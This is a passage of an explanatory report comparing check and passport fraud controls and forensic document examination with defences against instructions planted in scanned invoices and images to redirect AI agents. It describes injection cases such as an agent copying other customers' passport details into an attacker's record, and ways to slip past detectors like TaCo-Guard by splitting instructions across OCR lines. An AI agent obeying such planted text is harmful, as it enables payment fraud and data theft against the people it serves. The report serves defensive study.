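In *Check Fraud and CHECK 21's Indemnity Provision*, Abagnale and Litster quote the Federal Reserve's explanation of when the indemnity applies. Suppose a bank pays a fraudulent cashier's check after seeing only the substitute. The bank can claim if the amount was large enough that it would have inspected the original, and if the missing security features would probably have revealed the fraud. It can't claim if the amount was below its inspection threshold, because it would have paid anyway.

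This gives check issuers a reason to use features that don't survive scanning, since their absence from the image supports the claim. Abagnale and Litster recommend this strategy, but they designed a check paper to take advantage of it, so they have a commercial interest.

An office that scans and shreds its own post has no other party to claim from. If it hires a scanning company, it could write terms like Check 21's into the contract, as banks already do with customers who scan their own checks. But those terms would rarely cover a planted instruction, because the loss must result from something that the paper would have revealed and the image did not. A sentence in ordinary black type is equally visible on both.

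The legal definition of an alteration may not cover planted instructions either. On a completed check, an alteration is an unauthorised change that purports to modify someone's obligation. A note to an AI system that leaves the payee, amount and date unchanged would probably not qualify, though this is an interpretation of the wording and not a court's ruling.

### What an independent record can and can't do for an office

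Positive pay is the most useful check control for offices to copy. For an invoice, the independent record could be a purchase order, along with bank details that the supplier gave when the relationship began. If a planted instruction makes an agent enter $9,690 for an order of $969, ordinary software can compare the two amounts and hold the payment without having to find the instruction.

An agent that issues payments must not control the records those payments are compared with. If an agent follows an instruction on an invoice and issues a check to a thief, and the accounting system automatically adds that check to the list for the bank, positive pay will find a perfect match. Positive pay protects a company from changes made to a check after it is written, but not from being tricked into writing one. The same problem arises if the agent can edit the purchase orders or supplier bank details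 that its payments are compared with. The Federal Reserve advises businesses to have different people issue checks and reconcile accounts, and the same reasoning applies to software.

Many invoices have no independent record. A company decides what checks it writes, so it can list every genuine one before the bank sees any. But invoices come from outside the company, and the first bill from a new supplier, or the bill for an emergency repair, may be the only document that states the amount. In those cases, someone has to confirm the debt with a person who ordered the work, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.

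Comparing payments does not stop an instruction designed to steal data instead of money. In TrendAI's passport demonstration, the agent copied other customers' details into the attacker's record, and no payment took place. The replica bank could have checked the "issuing authority" field against a list of real passport authorities, which would probably have blocked that route. But a bank has no earlier record of a new customer's name to check against, so an attacker could try to have the stolen details written in the name field instead.

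## What did border authorities learn from passport fraud?

Each time governments made passports harder to alter, fraudsters turned to methods the new protection didn't cover, such as lying on the application form or using the passport of someone who looked like them. Border authorities also learned to have machines read only a few short fields from the page, and to have the issuing state digitally sign the data. Banks depend on these protections too, because they rely on government documents to confirm a new customer's name.

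### From altered photos to genuine passports

In older passports, the photo was a separate print under a laminate, and a forger could cut it out and put in another. GAO's *Border Security* (2007), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes how the State Department responded. From 1998, it printed a scanned photo directly on the page and improved the laminate. From 2005, it also issued passports with a chip that holds a digitally signed copy of the photo and personal details. The international passport standard, ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, once allowed stick-in photos but now forbids them. (ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency.)

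Forgers also changed the text, swapped pages or printed entire passports. In June 2006, printing errors revealed that a US passport carried by a Chinese citizen was counterfeit. In another case, a forger replaced the photo in a passport and then retouched the photo on the US visa inside to look more like the new one, evidently expecting an officer to compare the two.

A new passport design takes years to help prevent fraud, because old passports stay valid for up to ten years. In April 2007, Americans held 74 million valid passports. Only 2 million had a chip, and 20 million were of the 1994 design, which was particularly vulnerable to photo substitution. Most US ports of entry couldn't read the chips yet.

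The simplest way around a hard-to-forge passport is to use someone else's genuine one. GAO's figures for fiscal year 2006 show what US border officers caught.

| US document | Genuine, but carried by an impostor | Counterfeit or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Passport | 971 | 458 |
| Visa (a sticker in a foreign passport) | 173 | 2,865 |
| Border crossing card for Mexican citizens | 15,911 | 914 |

Impostors made up 80% of detected cases, but mostly because of the border crossing cards. They also outnumbered forgers two to one among passports, while forgery was far more common among visas. The figures exclude any look-alike or counterfeit good enough to fool the officer.

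Other people get a genuine passport by lying on the application. In about 65% of the 3,703 confirmed passport fraud cases that State Department investigators handled that year, the applicant had assumed another identity and supported it with genuine identification obtained by fraud. No examination of the passport would expose this, because the government issued it.

The European Commission's *Action plan to strengthen the European response to travel document fraud* (2016) describes the same shift and attributes it to better security features. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, detections of fraudulently obtained genuine documents rose by 76% and of impostors by 4%, while detections of counterfeits fell by 8%. One year of detections is weak evidence that security features caused the shift, especially in a period of unusual migration. In 2026 Frontex, the EU's border agency, still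 expected smugglers to use fake documents as well as fraudulently obtained ones and impostors, according to VisasNews' *Fake documents, visa misuse and tighter checks*.

### Two people on one passport

Face morphing blends photos of two people into a single picture that resembles both. Suppose a wanted criminal has a friend with a clean record. The friend applies for a passport with the blended photo, and the clerk sees a reasonable likeness. The passport is genuine and carries the friend's name, but the criminal can use it too. An automated border gate compares the traveller's live face with the photo on the chip, and a good enough blend matches either person (Ferrara and Franco, 2022).

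Two researchers pointed out this weakness in 2004, according to Busch (2019), but nobody showed that it could be exploited until Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni did so in *The Magic Passport* (2014).

Morphing defeats the chip's signature without breaking it. The state signs the photo it received, and in many countries the applicant supplies that photo.

Printing and scanning made morphed photos harder for early detectors to catch. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019), in *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources*, reported that detectors did well on digital images but that nobody had a satisfactory solution for printed and scanned ones. This is probably because detectors look for small flaws left by the blending, such as inconsistent skin texture, and printing and scanning blur them. The same process mostly worked against the attacker in the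 ballot experiment, but it helps the attacker here because the fraud depends on the overall look of the face, while detection depends on fine detail.

Detection has since improved. Ngan and Grother (2025) conclude in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that some detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in practice. According to the vendor Paubox's account of the report, a detector with only the suspect photo can catch up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of honest photos, but only if its developers trained it on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall below 40%. Detectors that also have a trusted photo of the person are more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of morphs.

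Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a passport office. The United States issued about 12 million passports in fiscal year 2006, and checking that many honest applications would produce around 120,000 false alarms. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported in May 2026 that face recognition itself isn't becoming more resistant to morphs. Ngan and Grother write that a trusted photo capture process reduces the threat significantly. A passport office can take the picture itself so that the applicant can't submit a morph.

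### The machine-readable zone

The machine-readable zone is the two lines of 44 characters at the foot of a passport's data page. ICAO defines it in its Doc 9303 standard, which gives every character position a set purpose.

| Line | Contents, with the number of characters |
|---|---|
| Upper | Document type (2), issuing state (3), name (39) |
| Lower | Passport number (9), check digit (1), nationality (3), date of birth (6), check digit (1), sex (1), expiry date (6), check digit (1), personal number or other optional data (14), check digit (1), overall check digit (1) |

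The machine-readable zone of a passport uses 37 characters: the capital letters A to Z, the digits 0 to 9, and the filler character "<", which separates parts of a name and pads unused space. It allows no punctuation or accents. A hyphen in a name becomes a filler, an apostrophe disappears, and the name field can't contain digits.

A check digit lets the reader test whether it has read a field correctly. Each character has a value $v_i$: digits keep their own value, A to Z count as 10 to 35, and the filler counts as 0. The weights $w_i$ run 7, 3, 1 and then repeat. The check digit is

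$$c = \Big(\sum_i w_i v_i\Big) \bmod 10$$

which is the remainder after dividing the weighted sum by 10. ICAO's specimen passport has the number L898902C3.

| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

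The products add up to 316, so the check digit is 6, and the specimen shows L898902C36. If a scanner mistakes the first 8 for a 3, the sum drops to 301. The expected check digit is then 1, which doesn't match the printed 6, so the software detects an error.

Mistaking one digit for another always changes the result, because none of the weights shares a factor with 10. Some confusions between letters and digits go undetected, such as reading G as 6. G counts as 16 and 6 as 6, and the difference of 10 leaves the check digit unchanged. The overall check digit uses the same arithmetic, so it would not detect the error either.

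A check digit can catch errors, but it doesn't stop forgers, because the method for calculating it is public. Someone who changes the specimen number to L898902C4 gets a sum of 317, prints 7 as the new check digit, and then recalculates the overall digit. Border systems therefore also compare the machine-readable zone with the details printed above it. A mismatch doesn't prove forgery, since states have issued genuine passports in which the two dates of birth differ.

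### What the chip's signature proves

The digital signature on a passport's chip ties the chip's data to the issuing state. The state calculates a short fingerprint of the data and signs it with a secret key, and a border reader verifies the signature with the matching public key. ICAO calls this test Passive Authentication. A forger can recalculate a check digit by hand, but can't produce a valid signature for an altered name or photo without the secret key.

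A signature doesn't prevent copying. In August 2006, the German consultant Lukas Grunwald copied the chip of a German passport at the Black Hat security conference. The Register's *How to clone the copy-friendly biometric passport* (2006) pointed out that he hadn't cracked anything. The copy contained the original data, so the original signature still matched it. Van Beek (2008) describes an optional defence, Active Authentication, in which the passport reader sends the chip a challenge and the chip signs it with a second secret key. A copy lacks this key because the original chip stores it in memory that outsiders can't read.

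Neither test helps if the passport reader doesn't perform it. ICAO notes that many states do not yet perform Passive and Active Authentication as the standard specifies. Software can also perform a test incorrectly. An August 2008 mailing-list post, *Kiwi expert cracks chip passport*, reports that a program for reading passports accepted invalid signed data.

### The passport that crashed its reader

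In 2007 Grunwald used a passport chip to attack the machine reading it. He copied a chip and altered the file that held the passport photo. Boing Boing (2007) reported on July 31 that the altered file had crashed two readers from different vendors.

The attack used a buffer overrun. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a piece of data, but a faulty program keeps writing when the data is too long, overwriting whatever is next in memory. An attacker who crafts the data carefully can make the computer run the excess as instructions.

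According to Fleximus Blog, which reposted a story from *Wired*, Grunwald tried the file on two readers on display at a security conference. SecurityInfoWatch's *Security Researcher Crashes e-Passport Readers* reported in August 2007 that, according to Grunwald, some airports used readers from the same makers. These accounts all rely on the *Wired* story and Grunwald's own word, and they describe a crash, not a takeover. According to TechRadar's *Biometric passport security under fire again*, Grunwald argued that he could probably exploit anything he could crash, for example to get a forged passport accepted. That is plausible for a buffer overrun, but he didn't demonstrate it.

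HITBSecNews' *RFID* (2007) blamed the reader's programmers, whose software should have rejected the data. Altering the photo file would also have invalidated the signature, so a reader that verified the signature before opening the photo could have stopped in time. This is an inference from how signatures work, and the reports don't describe the order in which the two readers performed these steps.

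The crash is an early case of someone using a document to attack the machine that reads it. As with a planted instruction, the attacker's data ended up controlling the software. But programmers can fix a buffer overrun by checking the length of the data, and there is no equally simple test for which sentences a language model should ignore.

A closer parallel appears in the 2008 mailing-list post, whose writer joked that a home-made chip could send a command to delete a database table in place of the machine-readable zone. That command needs punctuation that isn't among the zone's 37 permitted characters, so the fixed format would have blocked it, but only if the software enforced that format.

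### Which protections can an office copy?

Short fields leave little room for a planted instruction. In TrendAI's passport demonstration, software that read only the machine-readable zone would not have read the planted note. It also would not have read the "issuing authority" field, which appears only in the upper part of the page and has no fixed length under the standard.

An attacker who uploads a doctored picture can also put words in the machine-readable zone. The name field holds 39 characters, enough for about six English words, and allows no digits or punctuation. Six words might still influence a model, though none of these studies tested that. But an instruction that short could hardly specify which records to fetch and where to put them, and it couldn't include an account number.

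Signed data can replace reading the page. If a bank's software reads the chip and verifies the signature, the bank can take the name and date of birth from the chip and not show the language model a picture of the page. Border agencies are moving in this direction. *ICAO commits to progress in digitizing traveler identification systems* (McConvey, 2026) describes digital identity for travellers going from pilots into regular use, though systems from different countries still don't always work together or trust one another.

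Digital signatures would protect invoices less well than they protect passports. A passport's signature is useful against a dishonest traveller because the state, not the traveller, writes the data. A supplier writes its own invoice, so its signature would also cover any instruction it planted. The signature would still stop a stranger from posing as the supplier, and would make a dishonest supplier easier to identify afterwards.

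Most business documents have neither a fixed format nor a signature, probably for practical reasons. A passport records the same few facts about every holder, while an invoice may have to describe anything from gravel to legal advice. States follow one passport standard because their citizens need other states to accept their passports, but a customer owes a supplier money even if the invoice has the wrong layout. To check signatures, the customer would also need a trustworthy list of every supplier's public key. ICAO runs a directory that helps states share their keys, but a small business is unlikely to have a key and would have to pay for one that mostly benefited its customers.

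An office can require fixed formats for the parts of an invoice that control payment, such as the supplier number, the amount and the bank account, and it could ask large suppliers to print those in a digitally signed bar code. The description of the work has to remain free text, because somebody needs to know what the company is paying for. Complaints and lawyers' letters are almost entirely free text.

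## What can a forensic document examiner find?

A forensic document examiner can often tell whether someone added a line to a printed invoice, and can sometimes trace the page to a particular printer. These findings are about the page's history, so they don't show whether a sentence on it is safe for an AI system to read. An instruction that the sender printed with the rest of the invoice has the same history as the total and the payment terms.

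### The questions and the order of work

According to Devlin's *Forensic intelligence* (2024), an examiner's main tasks are to decide whether a document is authentic and to expose anything altered, removed or added. Examiners also try to link handwriting to a person and print to a machine, or to rule out a link. Many cases depend on the order of events, such as whether a person signed a contract before or after a clause was inserted.

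Examiners start with methods that leave the paper unchanged, because a test that removes ink or wets the sheet can destroy what a later test would have found. They look at the page under different kinds of light and through a microscope, then search for indentations, and sample the ink only if the question is still open. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 044*, which summarises the US standard on indentations, recommends examining documents before any chemical or destructive process and coordinating with other specialists. A fingerprint examiner's chemicals, for instance, can make ink run and flatten indentations.

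### Light, ink and toner

Low-angle light, from a lamp almost level with the page, casts shadows that reveal dents, fibres roughened by an eraser, and toner raised slightly above the paper.

Ultraviolet light makes most white office paper glow, because manufacturers add brighteners to it. Chemicals that remove ink often change the glow around the erased text, and a sheet swapped into a longer document may glow differently from the others. Ultraviolet light would also reveal an instruction written in fluorescent ink.

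Infrared light can distinguish inks that look identical. One black ink may absorb it and stay dark in an infrared photograph, while another lets it through and disappears. Some inks also luminesce, meaning they absorb visible light and give off a faint infrared glow. *Characterizing pen strokes produced using various commercially available thermochromic inks* tested pens whose ink turns colourless when rubbed. The erased writing stayed invisible in photographs of reflected infrared but luminesced under cyan light. Most of the blue inks glowed so faintly that the researchers needed long exposures.

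Infrared doesn't separate every pair of inks. Black laser toner usually contains carbon, which absorbs infrared strongly, so text from two laser printers can look equally dark.

With a microscope, an examiner can usually tell laser printing from inkjet printing quickly. Toner melts onto the surface of the paper and leaves stray specks around the letters, while liquid inkjet ink soaks into the fibres and leaves softer edges. Telling two laser printers apart is harder and depends on small defects, such as a scratch that leaves the same mark at regular intervals down the page.

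An examiner may be able to tell which of two crossing lines was made first. INTERPOL's *Physical-Chemical Study of Crossed Line Intersection* describes a project in which 120 examiners from 54 countries worked on a common method, because earlier chemical techniques often destroyed the evidence. *AI-Driven HSI* (2025) reviews another approach, hyperspectral imaging, which records many narrow bands of light at every point on the page. Neither approach helps if the suspicious text doesn't cross another line, which is usually the case for a sentence in the blank part of an invoice.

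Chemical analysis can distinguish inks that look the same in every kind of light. *Forensic Analysis of Commercial Inks by Laser-Induced Breakdown Spectroscopy (LIBS)* describes using a laser to vaporise a speck of ink and identifying its elements from the light the vapour gives off. The researchers mention a line added to a contract as a typical problem. *A Comparative Study of MALDI MSI Versus DESI MSI* compares two forms of mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. The paper criticises traditional examination as prone to subjectivity because examiners rely on what they see.

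### Dents in the paper

Electrostatic detection reveals writing that left a dent but no ink. The examiner lays a thin plastic film over the sheet, charges the film and adds toner. The toner collects where pressure has disturbed the paper's fibres. If someone wrote a note on a sheet lying on top of the invoice, the note may appear.

The results can link one document to another or to a person, help to date a page, or show the order in which someone produced several pages. According to AAFS, the techniques may also work on marks left by fasteners, postal machines and the rollers that move paper through a device. Roller marks matter here because a planted instruction will usually be printed, and printing leaves no pen dents.

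Dents can also mislead, as in two cases from *An examination of handwritten signatures forged using photosensitive signature stamp*. In one, a suspect confessed to stamping a signature and then tracing it with an inkless pen, which gave the strokes the dents of real handwriting. In the other, a signature had dents in a few strokes and none of the obvious signs of a stamp, and four examiners gave different opinions.

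### Tracing the printer

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to their pages. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) reports that Timo Richter and Stephan Escher analysed 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. The dots identify the manufacturer, the printer's serial number, and the date and time of printing.

Schneier's *Secret Forensic Codes in Color Laser Printers* describes the dot pattern in Xerox's DocuColor printers, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had decoded. A grid of 15 by 8 positions repeats across every colour page. It holds up to 14 seven-bit numbers, which take up 98 of the 120 positions. The other 22 are for checks on the rows and columns. If dirt hides one dot, one row and one column fail their checks, and the missing dot is where they cross.

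An examiner can conclude little from finding no yellow dots. EFF warned in 2017 that all recent colour laser printers probably add some tracking code, though not always in yellow dots. It knew of no other kind of printer that deliberately encodes its serial number, so a sender can avoid the dots by using a black-and-white printer. Richter and Escher wrote a program that scrambles the dots.

Printers also leave unintended marks. *VIPPrint*, a study that links printed pages to printers, describes banding, a faint pattern of horizontal stripes caused by variation in a laser printer's parts. An examiner can compare such marks with sample pages from a suspected printer. Investigators should therefore secure the printer as well as the paper. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Collection and Preservation of Document Evidence* (2026) covers both.

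Even a certain match identifies only the machine, not the person who used it. If thirty people share an office printer, the match narrows the search to them and anyone else who could send files to that printer.

### How often are examiners wrong?

The best evidence on error rates is for handwriting comparison, and it comes mainly from one study. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) tested 86 practising examiners. The FBI funded the work, and several of the researchers worked in its laboratory.

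The researchers asked each examiner to make 100 comparisons over about ten months. Each comparison paired one questioned sample with up to five samples from a known writer. The known writer had also written the questioned sample in 44 of the 100, but the examiners didn't know the proportion. For the other 56, the researchers chose writers whose handwriting looked alike, including ten pairs of twins. The examiners chose from five conclusions, and the table shows how often they chose each.

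| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| The known writer wrote it | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| The known writer probably wrote it | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| The known writer probably didn't write it | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| The known writer didn't write it | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Examiners made a definite false match in 3.1% of the comparisons between different writers. The rate was 8.7% for twins and 2.5% for everyone else. Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 false matches, while 44 made none. Examiners' confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy. For one pair of twins, examiners made 23 false matches, counting repeats, and had rated 19 of those comparisons easy or very easy.

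When examiners saw the same samples again months later, they reached exactly the same conclusion 68% of the time. Two examiners reached exactly the same conclusion 40.4% of the time, though most disagreements were about how strongly to state a conclusion, and 1.2% of pairs contradicted each other outright. When one examiner made a definite false match, another made the same one in 7.9% of cases, so an independent second opinion should catch most of them.

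In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), the psychologist Kukucka argued that the 3.1% figure was too low. Removing the comparisons in which examiners reached no conclusion raised the rate to 3.6%, and then counting wrong "probably" answers as errors raised it to 8.2%. Among examiners who had finished every comparison, the rate was 9.1%, or one in 11. Kukucka also argued that jurors give "probably" as much weight as a definite match, and that checks by a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion are rare.

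Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners use "probably" to signal weaker evidence, and that the research Kukucka cited on jurors doesn't support his claim. They also rejected his suggestion that examiners had chosen to skip some comparisons. But they corrected his figure of 8.2% to 9.3%, and noted that they had already published that rate, among many others.

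The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which rate to emphasise. For a company deciding whether to accuse an employee, 9.3% is probably more useful, because an employer might act on a conclusion of "probably". Both figures come from deliberately similar handwriting, so the rate should be lower for the handwriting of ordinary colleagues.

A definite match also becomes less reliable as the number of suspects grows. Suppose an office compares a handwritten note with the writing of 20 employees, one of whom wrote it. At the study's rates, the 20 comparisons would produce an average of 0.54 correct definite matches and 19 × 0.031, or about 0.59, false ones, so a definite match would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. In the study, where almost half the pairs had the same writer, 93.1% of definite matches were correct. A real examiner should do better than this calculation suggests,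 because the employees' handwriting would vary more and the examiner could compare all 20 samples with one another.

These results would apply to a planted instruction only if someone wrote it by hand, for example on the memo line of a check. Even then, a few words give an examiner little handwriting to compare. Most of the study's questioned samples were about 45 or 130 words long, and the study excluded signatures and deliberately disguised writing. Its error rates also don't measure how reliably examiners distinguish inks or printers.

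Training was associated with more caution. Examiners who had at least two years of supervised training and hadn't testified before finishing it gave definite conclusions 35% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. When they declared a match, they were right 95.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the others. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Minimum Training Requirements for Forensic Document Examiners* (2026) cites the study and estimates that a trainee needs 4,000 hours to become competent. The standard is controversial, and ANSI (2026), the US standards institute, summarises an opponent's appeal, which argued that it abandoned a flexible 20-year-old framework without adequate justification. The standard's required syllabus covers typewriter ribbons, fax machines and charred paper, but not text addressed to software.

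### Two invoices

The table compares what an examiner might find on two invoices with the same planted instruction. The supplier printed and posted the first invoice without the instruction, and someone who handled the sheet before it was scanned added the line by putting the sheet through another printer. The supplier printed the second invoice with the instruction already in the text. The table's entries are based on how the methods work, not on tests of such pages.

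| Examination | Line added later | Instruction printed by the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the lines | A slight tilt or uneven spacing | Even lines |
| Microscope | Perhaps two kinds of print | One kind of print |
| Infrared | Perhaps two inks, but often no difference between black toners | No difference |
| Electrostatic detection | Perhaps roller marks from a second machine | Roller marks from one machine |
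| Yellow dots | Perhaps two patterns with different times | At most one pattern |
| Comparison with the supplier's earlier invoices | A match, except perhaps for the added line | A match throughout |

The attacker can make the added line on the first invoice harder to detect. Someone in the supplier's office could add it with the same printer a few minutes later. The toner would then match, and the examiner would have to rely on alignment, extra roller marks or the time encoded in the yellow dots. An attacker outside the office could scan the whole invoice, add the line to the scan and print a new sheet. That sheet would have only one toner and one set of roller marks, so the examiner would need to compare it with genuine invoices from the supplier to find a mismatch.

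On the second invoice, every test of authenticity correctly shows that the supplier printed the page and nobody changed it. The examination can still help after an incident if the supplier denies sending the invoice. A matching serial number or the same banding as on earlier invoices would be strong evidence that it came from the supplier's printer. That wouldn't show who wrote the instruction, because a dishonest manager, a single employee and an intruder who had changed the supplier's invoice template would all produce the same sheet.

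A document can also be altered without becoming dangerous to an AI agent. For example, clerks stamp invoices "received", write cost codes in the margin and correct misspelled names, each of which adds a second ink to the page.

### What could a scanner do?

Ultraviolet and infrared imaging are the easiest of these examinations to automate, since passport readers already take ultraviolet images. A scanner with ultraviolet and infrared lamps could flag a page on which one line looks different from the rest. *Quantitative Ink Analysis* (2023) uses hyperspectral imaging to estimate how many inks are on a page. In an accounts department, though, stamps and handwritten notes would cause many of the flags unless staff scanned the post before marking it.

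Software can also compare printers without special lamps. *Source Printer Identification using Printer Specific Pooling of Letter Descriptors* (2021) identifies the source printer from the texture of letters in scanned pages. The office would need sample pages from each supplier's printer, and those would go out of date as the printer changed or if the supplier replaced it. According to *Quantum-inspired K-nearest neighbors classifier for enhanced printer source identification*, a single printer's output varies with the toner level, the paper and the surroundings, and changes as the machine wears.

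A printer may be easier to recognise if the sender prints a special pattern. *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns* (2026) tested software that recognises the printer behind such a pattern and rejects copies, with an overall error rate of 0.023. If 2.3% of genuine invoices failed the test, an office receiving 1,000 a month would have to investigate 23 of them. The test also checks only the pattern, so it would miss a line added elsewhere on a genuine sheet.

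A scanner could look for yellow dots, but only in colour and at a high enough resolution.

Microscopy, electrostatic detection and chemical analysis need the original sheet and an expert's time. The City of San Diego's *Questioned Documents Unit Manual* (2019) treats a document as unsuitable for recovering covered-up writing if it isn't the original or if it is damaged, for example by crumpling, staining or shredding.

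Examiners are also scarce. OSAC, a body that coordinates US forensic standards, reports in *The future of forensic document examination services in the United States* (2026) that less than 7% of about 400 forensic laboratories examine documents. Three state laboratories closed their document units in 2024 and 2025. Private examiners also take civil cases, but no office could send them every invoice. Most offices would call one only after a suspicious payment, and by then they may have shredded the paper.

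## Can software detect a planted instruction?

Software can detect many planted instructions in digital files and screenshots, but nobody knows how well it would work on paper documents. None of the studies of these detectors used printed and scanned business documents. The most accurate method looks for text hidden inside a file, and a scan contains no such text. Other methods analyze the wording, examine the model's internals, or compare several images of the same page.

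### Comparing the file with the page

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) compares the text stored in a digital document with the text a person can see. The tool first compares the meaning of each block of text in the file with ten phrases typical of hidden instructions. If a passage is similar, the tool renders that part of the page as an image, runs OCR on it, and lists the words that are in the file but not in the image. It reports a hidden instruction when the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage. White letters, tiny type, text beyond the edge of the page and fonts with blank letters all produce the same mismatch, so the tool doesn't need a separate check for each.

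Murray tried the tool on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up files with a hidden instruction | 26 | Found all 26 |
| Real CVs, papers and other files with a hidden instruction | 113 | Found all 113 |
| Real files with a visible instruction | 6 | Flagged none |
| Papers accepted by a 2025 machine-learning conference | 3,257 | 3 false alarms (0.092%) |

The tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

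The perfect score on real files is little evidence that the tool can detect unfamiliar wordings, because Murray found most of those files by searching the web for phrases much like the ones on the tool's list. The tool found no hidden instructions in the conference papers, although Murray chose them because the organisers had reported such instructions in accepted papers. The authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

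Comparing a file's text with the output of OCR can't reveal a planted instruction when the page is only a scan. The file holds just a picture, so any text must come from running OCR on it. A second OCR run on the same picture would show no difference, whatever the page contained. Some scanners save a text layer with the image, but they make that layer with OCR too.

The method also doesn't flag visible instructions, even in a digital file. PhantomLint correctly passed the six files with visible instructions, because Murray designed it to find hidden text. On paper, a planted instruction has to be visible at least to the scanner.

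*CrackedPDFs* tested a detector that combined a PDF's wording with clues from its internal structure. It missed 2 of 973 hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files (4.0%). PromptGuard, a detector from Meta that received only the extracted text, found 25.2% of the instructions. A simple word-counting detector scored perfectly on the same files, but it had learned to recognise marks left by the program that generated the attacks. A detector checking a scanned paper document has only the text, as PromptGuard did, because the scan doesn't contain the structural clues found in the original PDF.

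### Scoring the words and blurring them

Li and colleagues, who photographed printed signs through smart glasses, also built TaCo-Guard, a four-step filter that evaluates the content of text in images.

1. An OCR program finds each region of text in the image.
2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives each region a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction.
3. The software blurs every region that scores above 0.7.
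4. The vision-language model receives the blurred image.

The filter made most of the attacks much less successful. In one task, the sign carried an instruction to output a fixed phrase instead of describing the scene. Without the filter, this attack worked every time on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. With the filter, it worked in 3.8% of cases on Gemini and 15.3% on Qwen. The filter was less effective when the task was to judge whether the way ahead was safe, where it reduced the attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 from 61.5% to 23.0%.

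TaCo-Guard needs only an image, so an office could run it on scans. However, Li and colleagues don't report how often it blurs harmless text, which an accounts department would need to know. If the filter blurred a supplier's request to pay into a particular account, the account number could become unreadable.

The signs were also easier to recognise than a careful attack on an office would be. Li and colleagues describe them as relatively explicit and don't report rewriting any to get past the filter. The scoring model reads the attacker's words too, so an attacker could try to influence it directly. A long instruction might also escape detection if the OCR program treats each printed line as a separate region. An instruction that runs over three lines would then reach the scorer in fragments, and perhaps none of them would score above 0.7.

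### Documents full of legitimate commands

Business documents contain many commands that their readers are supposed to follow. A contract sets out what each party shall do, and a form contains instructions on which boxes to complete and where to send the form. A detector that flagged every command would flag most incoming mail.

A document's wording often doesn't show whether a request is legitimate. Suppose a letter asks the customer to replace the bank details on file with the ones below. The sender could be a supplier who has changed banks, a fraudster trying to trick a clerk, or someone hoping that an AI agent will update the record. The letter could be identical in each case. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who sent it and whether anyone has confirmed the change, which the letter alone can't establish.

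Button labels and help text create a milder version of this problem on web pages, where current models already raise many false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages that were identical except that one page in each pair contained a planted instruction. Most of the instructions came from live websites. The table shows how five detectors did on the test pages. The researchers report accuracy and false alarms, and the share of attacks found is calculated from those two figures.

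| Detector | Input | Attacks found | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Page code | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Page code | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Small model trained on the pairs | Page code | 98% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | 83% | 28.1% |
| Small model trained on the pairs | Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |

The screenshot tests are the closest to a test on scanned documents. The small models had an advantage because they were trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. A detector trained on web pages would probably do worse on invoices, and nobody has published a comparable collection of scanned business documents for training one.

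A separate check is still worth having, even if the same model does the checking and the work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had 15 models carry out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged that page when its only job was to look for attacks.

### Signals inside the model

A planted instruction changes the calculations inside a model, and software with access to those calculations can look for the change. A vision-language model turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers. Li and colleagues' second defence compared these numbers for the original photograph and for the version that TaCo-Guard had blurred. Where the two differed unusually, it moved the original's numbers towards the blurred version's.

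The second defence was tested on two small models and one task, finding the exit. It cut the attack's success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TaCo-Guard alone had produced the same results, so the test shows no added protection. The second defence also depends on TaCo-Guard. If TaCo-Guard fails to blur an instruction, both images contain it and comparing them reveals no difference.

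Other methods don't need a cleaned copy. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five of them to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They gave the models text with and without planted instructions and scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Overall, the five methods scored between 0.683 and 0.935.

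One of the methods, *PIShield* (2025), uses the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt to detect attacks. It was much better at spotting attacks that the model resisted than attacks that the model obeyed.

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen: obeyed | Qwen: resisted | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving from the user's task to outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
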